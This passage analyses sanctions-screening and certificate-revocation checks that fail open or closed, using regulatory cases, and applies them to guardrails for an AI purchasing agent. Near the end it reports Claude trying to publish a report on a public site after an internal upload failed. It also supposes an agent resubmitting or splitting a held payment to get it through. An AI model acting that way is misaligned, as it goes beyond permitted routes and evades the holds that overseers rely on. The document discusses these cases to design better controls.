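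The same regulation treats the check on the payee's name differently. Before a payer authorises a transfer, the provider must compare the payee's name with the account number and warn the payer if they do not match, but it must not stop the payer from going ahead. If the payee's provider is unreachable for technical reasons, the payer should be told that the check was impossible and may still proceed, according to the European Commission's *Q&As on IPR implementation* (2024). The name check fails open with a warning, which is defensible if a person reads the warning. An agent's software might discard it, so the guardrail would have to hold the payment on both "no match" and "could not check".

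The Commission says that for a payment scheduled for a future date, the provider checks the name before the payer authorises the payment, not when it carries the payment out. If the agent schedules the heater payment 30 days ahead, 30 days pass between the name check and the payment. The provider keeps rescreening its customers for sanctions during that time.

### How fast "immediately" is

The regulation does not define "immediately", and payment providers asked the Commission's staff to put a number on it. The staff declined. Their answers, which have no legal force and which the Commission updated in July 2025, according to its page *Clarification of requirements of the Instant Payments Regulation* (2024), did settle several practical questions in the original July 2024 version:

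- The delay between a measure's entry into force and the end of the check should be as short as possible, and providers should automate the process as far as they can.
- If a new measure takes effect after the daily run, the provider must screen its customers a second time that day.
- Daily means every calendar day, including weekends and holidays.
- When a customer produces an alert, the provider should suspend that customer's instant transfers until it has confirmed that the alert is false.
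- The check includes the follow-up by a person, so a provider may not start it on one day and leave the alert for the next business day.

Wise would have failed several of these tests, although the rule did not yet exist and does not apply to British firms. Its reviewer reached the alert the next day, and Wise did not make a final decision until Monday. Article 5d would not have covered the withdrawal itself, because it is about instant transfers, which Wise had already suspended, and the money was withdrawn with a card. Only the general duty to freeze a listed person's funds would have applied, as it did in Britain.

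Providers also asked which list they should check their customers against. The Commission publishes a consolidated list of people and companies under EU financial sanctions, but with a disclaimer that only the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, is authentic. Banks therefore buy lists from private vendors, but they said these vendors might not be able to process a measure published late in the evening. They asked the Commission to drop the disclaimer and update its list immediately. Commission staff replied that the list was never meant for this purpose and that providers' compliance could not depend on how fast the Commission updated it.

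Most EU freezes apply from the day of publication, and the European Commission's staff describe compliance as an "obligation of result", meaning that effort alone is not enough. But the only authoritative text is in a legal journal, and someone has to turn it into data before software can compare it with a customer's name. This step seems to be the weakest part of the arrangement. At Wise, the equivalent step took 14 of the 17 hours before the alert.

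Ownership makes the task harder, because EU freezes extend to assets that a listed person owns or controls, and the regulation does not set common definitions of "own" and "control". The staff suggest that a provider can screen the registered owners of its business customers as well as the customers themselves. If a member state has its own list of companies that listed persons own or control, providers may still check individual payments against it.

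### Who bears the cost of a slow provider

When the construction firm pays a supplier by instant transfer, its bank is not allowed to check the supplier against the EU freeze lists. It relies on the supplier's bank to have done so. If that bank is slow to check, the firm's bank may help pay a listed company through no fault of its own.

The Commission's original draft dealt with this through compensation. Parltrack's *31 Amendments of Lídia PEREIRA related to 2022/0341(COD)* reproduces a draft recital, which proposed that a provider penalised because another had failed to screen in time should recover the penalty from that other provider. The law firm Arthur Cox described the same rule in *Instant euro credit transfers*. The adopted Article 5d contains no such clause, though some later summaries still report one, including Mondaq's *New EU regulation making euro instant payments available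 has been published*. The European Commission's staff say that, under the text in force, national law decides whether the penalised provider can claim compensation. The draft gave providers a clearer incentive to be fast, because a slow provider would have known that it had to pay for penalties it caused other providers.

A provider that complied fully with Article 5d might also want to use that as a defence. The law firm HFW says it would arguably be unreasonable to expect further checks from such a provider, but notes that the EU's sanctions regulations contain no express defence for instant payments. When providers asked whether they could claim an indemnity for payments that slipped through between daily runs, the Commission's staff answered only that they had to rescreen immediately. A court would probably be reluctant to punish a bank for omitting a check that the law forbade, but until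 a court rules that way, the bank carries some of the risk of a delay it cannot see.

Critics also question how much the rule simplifies screening in practice. It covers only EU asset freezes and bans on making funds available, so providers may still screen payments for trade sanctions, for American and British lists, and for money laundering. Hogan Lovells' *The Instant Payment Regulation and EU restricted party screening* points out that many providers will need to keep screening payments against the American and British lists, which would reduce the benefit. If a name is on both the American and EU lists, a provider that checks payments against the American one will still generate the false alert that the EU wanted to avoid. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Comments on the European Commission's proposal for a regulation on instant credit* (2022) had already urged lawmakers to consider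 how the change would interact with other rules. The European Commission's *Minutes of the meeting of 3 April 2025* (2025) record that, three months after the rule took effect, a group of payment experts still counted screening against international lists among the top ten obstacles to instant payments in shops.

Two lawyers also told Paperjam, a Luxembourg business magazine, that a second screening on the same day would put more operational constraints on providers.

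By October 2028, the Commission must report on how well Article 5d prevents "unnecessary hindering of instant credit transfers". Providers have to report the share of payments they reject because of sanctions, and the Commission's staff expected the first of these reports in April 2026, with figures going back to October 2022. These data should show whether wrongful rejections have fallen. In return for fewer such rejections, the rule accepts the risk that some payments reach listed people before a provider has finished rescreening. Nobody has to count these payments, so the data will not show how many there were.

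### The EU rule against the MidFirst clock

MidFirst's payments were not EU instant transfers, but their times make a useful test of the rule. The question is how many of the 34 payments a bank would have let through if it had blocked the accounts after a given delay:

| Delay from listing to block | What could produce it | Payments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 h 24 min | Rescreening as soon as the list changes, with current data | None |
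| 1 h 24 min to 5 h 12 min | The same, with slow data or a slow run | Up to five, worth up to $604,000 |
| 14 h 24 min | A nightly run at 3:00 a.m. | All five from the first day, worth $604,000 |
| 17 h 15 min | Wise's time from listing to alert | All five from the first day, worth $604,000 |
| 14 days | MidFirst's monthly run | All 34, worth $613,879 |

A provider that met only the daily minimum would have done little better than MidFirst in dollar terms. Nearly all the protection comes from the duty to rescreen immediately. Getting the new names within the first hour is harder than rescreening. A provider can probably rescreen in minutes, since it has to compare only the new names with its customers and can suspend a matching account automatically before anyone reviews the alert.

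The EU rule's ban on checking payments matters only between the arrival of a new entry and the end of the rescreening. A payment check uses the same copy of the list as a customer check, so it cannot catch a name that has not yet reached the copy. If a bank receives the entry at 12:50 p.m. and needs until 2:50 p.m. to go through all its customers, a payment check would stop a transfer at 2:00 p.m. that the EU rule lets through. If the bank finishes by 1:00 p.m., the ban makes no difference to this transfer. The rule is therefore reasonable for providers that rescreen quickly but poor for slow ones, which would benefit from payment checks as a second safeguard.

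Article 5d binds payment providers, not their customers, so the construction firm may still check the supplier's name against the current list just before its agent sends the money. It has good reason to do so, since its bank will not, and a payment that arrives in ten seconds leaves no time to cancel. False alerts are also easier for the firm to handle, because it can hold one heater order for an hour while someone compares registration numbers, whereas the bank has to answer within ten seconds for every customer.

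### American guidance: take the doubtful payment out of the queue

OFAC addressed the same conflict between speed and screening in its September 2022 guidance on instant payments, which lets each bank decide whether and how to screen them according to its own assessment of the risk. Unlike the EU, which forbids a check on the payment, OFAC encourages the designers of payment systems to allow "exception processing", which takes a doubtful payment out of the automatic flow so that the bank can investigate. It also wants the systems to let banks message each other about a possible match. OFAC warns that without such messages, banks may let payments through on too little information or refuse large numbers of harmless ones.

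Exception processing is a hold on a single payment. OFAC's approach allows a bank to delay a payment this way, so the payment is no longer reliably instant, whereas the EU wanted customers to be able to count on the ten seconds.

Part of OFAC's reasoning does resemble the EU's. OFAC considers purely domestic instant payments less risky because American banks should be screening their own customers at regular intervals. But only two months earlier, OFAC had published the case of MidFirst, an American bank that screened its customers once a month. Another bank that received money from one of the two customers on that first afternoon would have had no way of knowing that MidFirst screened only monthly.

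OFAC also rates a payment as less risky if it fits a pattern that the bank has already examined and cleared. A company could program its agent the same way, so that routine orders from known suppliers go through at once and a first payment to a foreign supplier waits for review. This would save a lot of work and catch unusual payments, but it would miss a new designation, because the heater supplier that passed in March looks just as familiar the day after the government lists it. Only a check against the current list would catch that, and even a timely check doesn't help if it stops nothing, as happened at Payoneer, Vanquis and Starling.

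## Sanctions checks that ran but stopped nothing: Payoneer, Vanquis and Starling

Payoneer, a New York company that transfers money online, used software that flagged suspicious payments and held them for review. When the reviewers fell behind, the software released flagged payments that nobody had looked at. The check failed open because of this backlog, even though the list and the software were both available.

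OFAC (2021) counted 2,220 apparent violations between February 2013 and February 2018, worth about $794,000 together, and Payoneer settled for $1,385,901.40. (OFAC had first announced 2,260 violations and a settlement of $1,400,301.40, and later corrected both figures.) OFAC named four causes:

1. The matching software was too weak to flag some names that were close to an entry on the sanctions list.
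2. The software did not compare bank identifier codes, even where the list included them.
3. During backlogs, the software automatically released flagged payments without review.
4. Payoneer paid too little attention to sanctioned places, especially Crimea. It did not monitor customers' internet addresses or flag postal addresses there.

The release does not break down the violations by cause, so the number caused by the backlogs is unknown. All but 19 of the payments were for parties in places such as Crimea, Iran, Sudan and Syria, and the other 19 were for people or companies on OFAC's list. The fourth cause therefore probably accounts for most of the violations.

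Releasing payments during a backlog is still a bad rule, because it makes the check weakest on the busiest days. Suppose reviewers can handle 100 alerts a day. If the software raises 120, one in six goes through unreviewed, and if it raises 400, three in four do. The busiest days are likely to follow a large batch of new designations. *Sanctions systems and controls* (2023), a review of more than 90 firms by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, found that many had significant backlogs of alerts after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Someone who knew about the rule could also create a backlog on purpose by submitting harmless payments under suspicious names.

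Payoneer now holds flagged payments during a backlog, and OFAC advises other firms to hold them until someone has reviewed them.

The Federal Reserve's *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) describe an American instant-payment system with the opposite default: it rejects a payment if the receiving bank does not answer in time. The bank can accept the payment, reject it or "accept without posting", which is a hold. The money moves between the two banks, but the customer does not get it while the receiving bank investigates. The bank normally has until midnight Eastern time on the next business day to decide, unless the law might forbid it to accept or reject the payment. The rule behind this is in *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (2022), published in the eCFR, the online edition of American federal regulations. A bank may ask for more time if it has reasonable cause to believe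 that the customer may not be allowed to receive the money, and the official commentary gives a possible sanctions violation as an example.

### Vanquis: an alert that waited a week

In a report published in September 2025, OFSI says it told Vanquis, a British bank that issues credit cards, that a suspected customer would be designated the next day under counter-terrorism rules. It did not name the customer. On the day of the designation, OFSI updated the sanctions list and emailed its subscribers.

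The bank's software raised an alert at about 08:30 the next morning and put it in a queue. At 09:43 the customer withdrew £200 in cash. Five days after the designation, the customer spent £8.99. Vanquis first reviewed the alert on the eighth day and restricted the account within hours.

OFSI counted it in the bank's favour that the withdrawal came within 24 hours of the designation. The designation must therefore have been made after 09:43 on the first day, so the software took less than 23 hours to raise the alert. The alert then waited about seven days. The table compares what happened with three alternatives.

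| Scenario | Account usable for | £200 withdrawal | £8.99 purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | About 8 days | Goes through | Goes through |
| Instant alert, same wait for review | About 7 days | Goes through | Goes through |
| Same alert, review after one day | Under 2 days | Goes through | Stopped |
| Same alert, automatic suspension | Under 23 hours | Stopped | Stopped |

Instant detection would not have stopped either transaction. Vanquis aimed to review alerts within a day, but a review that took the full day would still have come too late to stop the withdrawal. Only suspending the account by default when an alert was raised would have stopped both.

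If a is the time until the alert and r is the time from the alert to its review, a listed customer can use an open account for a + r, or only for a if the alert suspends the account. Suspension also locks out innocent customers with similar names until the review, which is why Wise left its cards active, but complaints from these customers make a backlog easier to notice.

Vanquis had a backlog because it was repairing an earlier failure. In 2024 it discovered that its screening system was wrongly closing some alerts as duplicates. To find what it had missed, the bank generated many alerts for people to check and moved staff to this work from the team that normally reviewed new ones. OFSI accepted that the original fault was outside the bank's control but criticised the bank for not keeping the normal reviews going. OFSI judged the breach moderately severe and published the report instead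 of imposing a fine.

OFSI does not explain why the system mistook the alerts for duplicates. Banks have good reason to suppress repeats, because reviewers would otherwise have to clear the same false match after every run. But a clearance is a stored result that can become wrong when the list changes. A reviewer might correctly decide in March that a customer is not the listed person with the same name, and in April the government might list a second person with that name, who is the customer. The bank could avoid this by making each clearance version-bound, so that it lapses when the list entry or the customer's record changes.

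Vanquis could have acted on the warning even without a name, by assigning someone to the next morning's queue or by suspending every account that matched a newly added entry until someone had reviewed it. Few accounts are likely to match one day's new entries, so the suspensions would have inconvenienced few people.

The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), which draws on assessments of more than 150 firms since 2022, found the same weakness elsewhere. Some firms did not properly restrict accounts while they investigated possible matches. About 44 percent of firms resolved customer alerts within one working day on average, but more than a quarter took three to five days. The FCA also reports that customers have moved money out of their accounts shortly after a designation, as happened at MidFirst. Its 2023 review found that many firms with backlogs were already blocking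 accounts or payments as soon as an alert came up, so blocking by default is feasible.

### Starling: 39 names out of 3,088

At Starling, an app-based British bank, the fault was in the comparison itself. From 20 July 2017, a wrong setting made the software compare individual customers only with listed people who had British citizenship or residence, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). These were 39 of the 3,088 people and companies on the list, or 1.3 percent. At least one listed person opened an account.

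On 30 January 2023, Starling's compliance staff found that the software had raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers since 1 July 2022. The bank screened its customers every 14 days, so about 15 runs had found nothing. Starling corrected the setting and screened all 3.5 million current customers in February. This produced about 48,000 alerts, or one for every 73 customers.

The 14-day interval dated from when Starling was much smaller, and the bank now screens daily. But daily screening against a current list would still have missed 3,049 entries with the wrong setting. Correcting the setting alone would have let even the 14-day schedule pick up a new entry after a week on average.

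In March 2021, the FCA warned Starling in a letter that it was screening customers only against listed people known to live in Britain or have links to it, although the bank's own policy promised more. The FCA also criticised the bank for accepting the resulting risk with little explanation. Yet according to the notice, Starling did not discover the wrong setting until January 2023, and the notice does not explain why it took so long. Perhaps managers saw the narrow scope as a policy choice and never learned that it left only 39 names.

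Only part of the £28,959,426 fine concerned sanctions. The FCA had two grounds:

- Starling's controls against financial crime, particularly its sanctions screening, were inadequate.
- In September 2021, Starling had accepted a ban on opening accounts for high-risk customers, and it then opened 54,359 accounts for 49,183 of them.

The second ground alone accounts for £959,426 of the fine, the income Starling earned from those customers plus interest. The other £28 million is £40 million less a 30 percent discount for settling. It covers both grounds, and the FCA did not divide it between them.

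The breaches of the ban also came to light through a failed update. Starling had a control meant to keep out former customers whose accounts it had closed over financial crime concerns. The control "had not updated correctly", and 294 of these former customers had opened new accounts.

### What would have exposed the failures

In their documents, the regulators call for several kinds of monitoring and testing. The table lists these separately from measures that can only be inferred from the three cases.

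| Measure | Failure it could have exposed | What regulators name | What is inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted test entries | Starling's setting, Payoneer's weak matching | Testing of the matching software (OFAC, FCA) | Running tests continuously in the live system, through to the block |
| Counts of list entries | Starling's setting | Controls to ensure that list updates are complete (FCA) | Counting the entries that can produce a match |
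| Alarm when alerts stop | Starling's seven months without an alert | Monitoring of alert volumes and trends (FCA) | An automatic alarm and its threshold |
| Queue-age limits | Vanquis's waiting alert, Payoneer's backlogs | Time limits for alerts (FCA), counts of alerts awaiting analysis (FCA) | Automatic suspension at the limit |
| Version control | Changes to Starling's list or settings | Version control of lists and management of settings (FCA) | Storing the version and settings with every result |

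A tester plants a test entry by creating a fictitious customer with a listed person's name, then checks whether the bank suspends the account. At Starling, a randomly chosen entry would have had a 98.7 percent chance of exposing the fault. The chance that two random entries would both have raised an alert, and so hidden the fault, was about 1 in 6,400. But a tester who chose a listed person living in London would have got an alert and concluded that the system worked.

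Rarer faults take more tests to find. If a share f of the entries cannot produce a match, n random tests all miss the fault with a probability of about (1 − f)ⁿ. A fault that affects 1 percent of entries takes 299 tests to find with 95 percent probability. If there are only a few thousand entries, testing them all is simpler. In its own tests, the FCA found faults that a small sample could easily miss. Some firms' software ignored one-word names or names with digits, and some names failed without an alert because they exceeded a system's character limit.

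The test also has to continue after the alert. At Vanquis, a test with a fictitious customer would have produced an alert the next morning and looked like a success unless someone then tried the card. At Payoneer, a test would have revealed the rule only if it ran during a backlog.

Counting the names on the list might not have revealed Starling's fault either. The FCA traced the fault to the matching step, so the bank's copy may well have contained all 3,088 names. It is more useful to count the entries the software compares with customers and the payments it screens. The FCA describes a wholesale bank where a failed data feed left a set of transactions unscreened for an extended period, until an internal review found the problem. The bank would probably have noticed much sooner if it had compared the number of payments sent with the number screened each day.

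An alarm that warns when a screening system stops producing alerts should count all alerts, including false ones. The FCA reports that 95 percent of the firms that screen customers automatically or repeatedly had found no true match among their customers since 2022. A count of true matches alone will therefore usually be zero, whether or not the system works. False alerts at least show that the software is still comparing names.

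If a working system raises an average of λ alerts per run and they occur independently, the chance of k runs in a row without any is e^(−λk). With an average of just one alert per run, the probability is 0.7 percent for five empty runs and about 3 in 10 million for 15. But λ is hard to choose. Starling's setting had been wrong since 2017, so an alarm based on the bank's own history would have treated a very low number of alerts as normal. Planted entries avoid this because the tester knows how many alerts they should produce.

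A limit on how long alerts can wait for review needs to trigger an action when it is missed. Vanquis had a one-day target, but the account stayed open when the bank missed it. Payoneer's software responded to backlogs by releasing the payments. Suspending the account or payment is safer than either. If missing the limit only puts pressure on reviewers, they may clear alerts carelessly. In another case the FCA describes, analysts at a wholesale bank skipped mandatory steps while trying to meet internal targets, and missed the link between some ships and their sanctioned owner.

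Version control would help mostly with the clean-up. If a firm stores each "no match" result with the list version and settings used, it can identify which results are affected when it discovers a fault. Clean-ups can be very large. Starling had also been screening payments with a tool designed for screening customers, so it went back over almost 4 million payments from 2017 onwards. The review took 16 months and produced 795,712 alerts.

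### Human review at machine speed

A purchasing agent can fill a review queue much faster than a company's staff can empty it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the construction firm's agents make 2,000 payments a day and the guardrail flags 1 percent of them. At 15 minutes each, one person can review the 20 alerts in five hours. If the agents start making 20,000 payments a day, the 200 alerts need 50 hours of work. Two reviewers working eight hours each can clear 64, so the queue grows by 136 a day. Under Payoneer's rule, the agents would make those 136 flagged payments a day without review. If the firm held flagged payments until someone reviewed them, suppliers would go unpaid, and the firm would soon press its reviewers to work faster.

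People can get into the habit of approving requests quickly. Claude Code, Anthropic's software agent for programmers, used to need its users' approval for individual actions, and they approved 97 percent of the requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). To test how carefully people read these requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and its success rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

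Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and the testers were not working on their own projects. A trained sanctions reviewer who compares dates of birth would probably do better than these testers. But most alerts in sanctions queues are also false, so reviewers have the same reason to stop expecting a real one.

Trained reviewers make mistakes too. Bank of Scotland's sanctions screening had missed a differently spelled name, but a separate check for politicians and other prominent people flagged the customer on 7 February 2023. According to Solicitor News' *£160,000 sanctions fine issued after screening failures at major UK bank*, the review found that the customer was under UK sanctions but wrongly concluded that both Britain and the EU had removed the name. Only the EU entry had changed, and the account stayed open until 24 February.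 In *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026), OFSI concludes that staff need explicit instructions on when and how to escalate a suspected match.

The firm can let software clear alerts where a registration number or date of birth rules out a match, so that fewer alerts reach people. It can also measure its reviewers' attention the way Anthropic did, by placing a few known matches in the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

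People may also pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it proposed but 3 percent of its requests for individual actions. This difference is only suggestive, because people can reject a plan for reasons other than danger. But a reviewer who approves a supplier once, with all the documents at hand, will probably look more closely than one who approves its fortieth invoice. The approval would have to lapse whenever the sanctions list or the supplier's ownership changed.

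An agent may also keep trying to make a payment that has been held, whereas an employee would probably ask the compliance department what was wrong. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automated check blocked it. A purchasing agent might likewise resubmit a held payment every few minutes or split it into smaller ones, and each attempt could add an alert to the queue. If the guardrail closed these alerts as duplicates, it could also close a real one, as the system at Vanquis did. The hold has to cover every way of paying the supplier anyway, so the guardrail can attach each new attempt to the original alert and give the reviewer one case to decide.

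## Revoked web certificates and access tokens

Payoneer's software released flagged payments whenever its reviewers fell behind. Similarly, for years, most web browsers loaded a page even if they could not find out whether the website's certificate had been revoked. Engineers argued about this for more than a decade. Their answers are useful for a purchasing agent, which connects to suppliers' websites and has its own credentials.

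A web certificate is a signed file that ties a domain name to a public key. The website keeps the matching private key secret and uses it to prove its identity when a browser connects. A certificate authority (CA) signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Each certificate has an expiry date, but the CA may have to revoke it sooner, either because a thief has stolen the private key and can impersonate the site or because the CA discovers that it issued the certificate by mistake.

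A domain can also change hands before its certificate expires. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) examines 675,000 certificates that were still valid after their domain names had lapsed. About 33,000 of these names had been registered again, so the previous owner could hold a working certificate for somebody else's domain.

A certificate authority (CA) can revoke a certificate before it expires. Revocation does not change the certificate file, so a browser has to learn of the revocation from somewhere else.

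### Lists and live queries

The older method is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file listing the serial numbers of unexpired certificates that a CA has revoked. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) reproduces a CRL with 1,562 entries from Let's Encrypt, the largest CA. Let's Encrypt issued it on 22 April 2026 and gave 1 May as the date of the next update. Software that followed the rules could therefore keep using this copy for nine days and miss every revocation made during that time.

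CRLs can also be large. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) reports that the median certificate had a CRL of 51 kilobytes, but some CRLs reached 76 megabytes, a download few people would wait for before a page opened.

The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaces the download with a query about a single certificate. The browser sends the serial number to the CA's server and gets back a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The answer can still be out of date, because the CA generally takes it from its latest CRL and the browser may store it for days. "Good" means only that the CA has no revocation on record for that number, and the standard allows this answer even if the CA never issued such a certificate. Similarly, a "no match" from a sanctions check means only that the list has no matching entry.

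### When the query gets no answer

Browser engineers call failing open "soft-fail" and failing closed "hard-fail". Almost all browsers failed open. Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome at Google, compared this practice to a seat belt "that snaps when you crash" in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on the blog ImperialViolet.

To use a stolen certificate, an attacker must get the victim's browser to connect to an impostor instead of the real site. This usually means controlling the victim's connection, for example by running a fake wireless network in a café. The browser's query to the CA travels over the same connection, so the attacker can block it. The browser then gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate.

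Langley allowed that the check might work 99 percent of the time, but that figure doesn't measure the share of attacks it catches, because the query fails when somebody is attacking. Dean and Hu's repeated file checks failed for a related reason. Their attacker could also influence the conditions under which the checks ran.

Some attackers cannot block the query, such as those who have hijacked a domain's DNS record to send visitors worldwide to the wrong server. *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a later post by Langley, argues that they can get around the check in two other ways. They can save a "good" answer from before the revocation and present it until it expires, which takes days. Or they can apply for a new certificate, since their control of the domain lets them pass the CA's ownership test. If the real owner gets that certificate revoked, the attackers can go to another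 CA.

Langley made an exception for signed programs and documents. Someone who emails a malicious program to a victim usually can't control the victim's connection, so even a check that fails open makes the attack harder. The dealer credential in the heater example is closer to this case. A supplier whose credential the manufacturer has revoked can send the construction firm an old copy of it, but can't normally stop the firm from reaching the manufacturer's revocation list.

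Langley also rejected the obvious remedy of making browsers fail closed. Hotel networks often block all traffic until a guest has logged in on a secure page, so the browser could not check that page's certificate. A CA's server would also become a single point of failure for every site it had certified, which would attract attackers who wanted to take those sites down. Cloudflare's *High-reliability OCSP stapling and why it matters* likewise argues that if browsers failed closed, an OCSP outage would be an internet outage.

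Liu and colleagues disagreed. They thought failing closed would inform users better about the risk and might put useful pressure on CAs with unreliable servers. They also pointed out that CAs could copy their signed answers to many servers around the world, as companies already do with other web content. This deals with part of the problem, but the pressure on a careless CA would come from people who could not open their bank's website and had not chosen the CA. The servers were also not very reliable. *Is the web ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* (Chung, 2019) describes a study in which 36.8 percent of OCSP servers had at least one outage, typically lasting a few hours.

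### Making the website bring the proof

With stapling, the website's server regularly fetches a signed OCSP response about its own certificate and sends it along with the certificate. The browser does not have to contact the CA, which saves time and avoids revealing to the CA which sites people visit.

Stapling alone does not solve Langley's problem, because an impostor can leave the answer out and the browser will fail open as before. The must-staple flag was meant to prevent this by making browsers that enforce it refuse any flagged certificate that arrives without a current answer. An impostor cannot remove the flag, because it is part of the signed certificate. The impostor can still use an old "good" answer, but only until that answer expires.

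Must-staple makes failing closed much more tolerable. Suppose an answer is valid for seven days and the site's server fetches a new one every day. The CA's server could then be down for six days before the site became unreachable. A browser that queries the CA's server itself can wait perhaps a second for an answer before the user gets impatient.

The scheme needed support from CAs, browsers and web servers, and most did not provide it. Chung reports that Firefox was the only major browser that enforced the flag. Apache and Nginx, two widely used web server programs, did not fetch answers in advance. The Internet Architecture Board pointed out that the flag also makes a site depend on its CA to supply answers whenever they are needed. Few site owners adopted the flag. According to Let's Encrypt, a very small percentage of its subscribers asked for it, and Let's Encrypt stopped accepting such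 requests in May 2025.

### How often browsers checked

Liu and colleagues measured how well the older system worked, using 74 scans of the internet from October 2013 to March 2015. CAs had revoked more than 8 percent of the about 5.1 million website certificates that had been valid at some point. The share was probably unusually high because Heartbleed, a software flaw that could expose private keys, was discovered during this period and led to a wave of precautionary revocations. Almost 1 percent of the certificates that servers were still presenting had been revoked.

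They also tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. No mobile browser checked for revocation. When revocation data were unavailable, every browser except Internet Explorer accepted the website's certificate. Only 3 percent of certificates came from servers that supported stapling.

Chrome had by then given up live queries in most cases. Google instead compiled daily lists of important revocations, called CRLSets, and sent them to users through Chrome's update system. Liu and colleagues found that these lists covered 0.35 percent of all revocations. By August 2025 they still covered only about 1 percent, or 35,000 out of 4 million, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, still describes the lists as a subset and says Chrome does not generally make online checks.

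A small list could be enough if it contained the dangerous revocations and left out the administrative ones, such as a company replacing a certificate early. Google had hoped that CAs would label revocations to distinguish the two, but Langley wrote in 2014 that this mostly had not happened. Mozilla reports that about half of all revocations still have no stated reason, and that CAs often use the reasons ambiguously. A firm that keeps only the "serious" entries from someone else's list therefore relies on labels that may be missing.

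### Two incidents: a wrong answer and a slow one

The GlobalSign incident shows how caching can prolong a mistake. Like most certificate authorities, GlobalSign signs websites' certificates with intermediate certificates, which depend on a root certificate. Around 7 October 2016, it revoked a certificate that linked two of its roots. This did no harm until about 11:10 GMT on 13 October, when GlobalSign's OCSP server also began giving out information about the revocation, and some browsers began treating several intermediate certificates as revoked. Every website certificate under those intermediates then looked invalid in those browsers. The SSL Store's *GlobalSign Certificate Problems Accidentally Block Sites* lists Wikipedia, *The Guardian* and Dropbox among the sites affected.

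GlobalSign blamed the browsers for drawing the wrong conclusion, in a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Certificate Snafu Forces Global Sites Offline*. Fastly, which delivers web pages for other businesses, blamed an error in how GlobalSign had compiled its answers.

GlobalSign removed the wrong answers, but they were valid for four days and many computers had already stored them. Fastly's *GlobalSign TLS certificate revocation errors* explains that users could clear the stored answers by hand, but most did not know how, and the instructions did not always work. Fastly gave affected customers new certificates from a different intermediate, so the stored answers about the old certificates no longer mattered. Not all browsers made OCSP queries, so only some users were affected, and Fastly saw no notable fall in traffic.

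Under the four-day limit, a stored "good" answer can hide a real revocation for up to four days, and a stored "revoked" answer can block an innocent site for just as long. A guardrail can set a different limit for each answer. Because refusals are rare, the firm could query the manufacturer again every few minutes after a "revoked" answer while reusing "good" answers for longer. Frequent rechecks would not have helped during the hours when GlobalSign's server was wrong, but they could have shortened the four days that followed.

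In November 2020, when someone opened an app on a Mac, the system sent Apple an OCSP query to check whether the developer's certificate was still good. On the afternoon of 12 November, Apple's server stopped responding properly. It gave no wrong answers, but apps took minutes to open or did not open at all. The Mac Observer's *Was Your Mac Slow on Thursday?* (2020) reports that the trouble lasted about an hour, while The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020) reports that it lasted several hours.

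The Mac was supposed to fail open, launching the app without a check if it had no internet connection or something blocked the route to Apple's server. But the server was still reachable, so the Mac kept waiting for a reply. *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020) quotes the developer Jeff Johnson, who traced the problem and found that blocking the connection fixed it. A short time limit would have had the same effect. A guardrail that fails open only when the connection is refused, and waits indefinitely when it is slow, behaves in a way nobody chose. To prevent this, the software should apply its rule for outages no later than Gilbert and Lynch's bound for a reply, 2t + p.

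Apple had a good reason to use live OCSP queries, which let it block malicious software within minutes. The Eclectic Light Company believes that macOS previously kept a local database of revoked certificates, which Apple updated at most once every couple of weeks. After the incident, Apple promised that within a year it would introduce an encrypted form of the check, add strong protection against server failure and let users opt out. Nine months later, *Is Apple keeping its promises over online OCSP certificate checks?* (2021) found no sign of the encryption or the opt-out, but there seemed to have been no further outages.

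### A complete list on every computer

Live queries about website certificates are now disappearing. The CA/Browser Forum, a group of CAs and browser makers that sets the rules for web certificates, made OCSP optional and CRLs mandatory, according to heise online's *Schedule published*. On 6 August 2025, Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service, which handled about 340 billion queries a month at its busiest. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason, because each query told Let's Encrypt which site someone at a particular internet address was visiting. The service also took considerable resources to run.

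Firefox now uses a system called CRLite to download a compressed list of all the revocations it needs. The revocation lists from all the certificate authorities that Mozilla recognises total about 300 megabytes. CRLite downloads about 300 kilobytes a day on average, with a 4-megabyte snapshot every 45 days and small updates in between.

The compression relies on knowing every certificate in advance. CAs record the certificates they issue in public logs, so Mozilla can compile both the revoked and the unrevoked ones. It then builds a filter in two levels:

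1. The first level is a very compact test that recognises every revoked certificate, but also matches some good ones by accident.
2. Mozilla runs all the logged certificates through the first level, finds the accidental matches, and adds a second level that corrects them.

The result is exact for the certificates that Mozilla included, although the first level alone can give wrong answers. Mozilla turned CRLite on for all desktop users in Firefox 137 and planned to stop OCSP queries for ordinary certificates in Firefox 142. It has also prepared CRLite for Android, where Liu and colleagues had found no revocation checking.

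CRLite answers Langley's objection well because Firefox looks up the certificate on the user's own computer, leaving no query to block at the moment of the attack. An attacker can still block the updates, but has to do so continuously from the time of the revocation. Firefox updates its list every 12 hours, so the delay is up to 12 hours plus the time the CA and Mozilla need to publish the change. This is slower than an ideal live query but faster than GlobalSign's four-day answers.

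A purchasing agent may get none of this protection, because it often connects through command-line tools or software libraries instead of a browser. According to Ochtman's *Upki*, such programs do not check for revocation on Linux, which runs many servers. Windows and macOS have system services for checking revocation. An agent on a Linux server could therefore send an order to an impostor whose certificate Firefox would reject.

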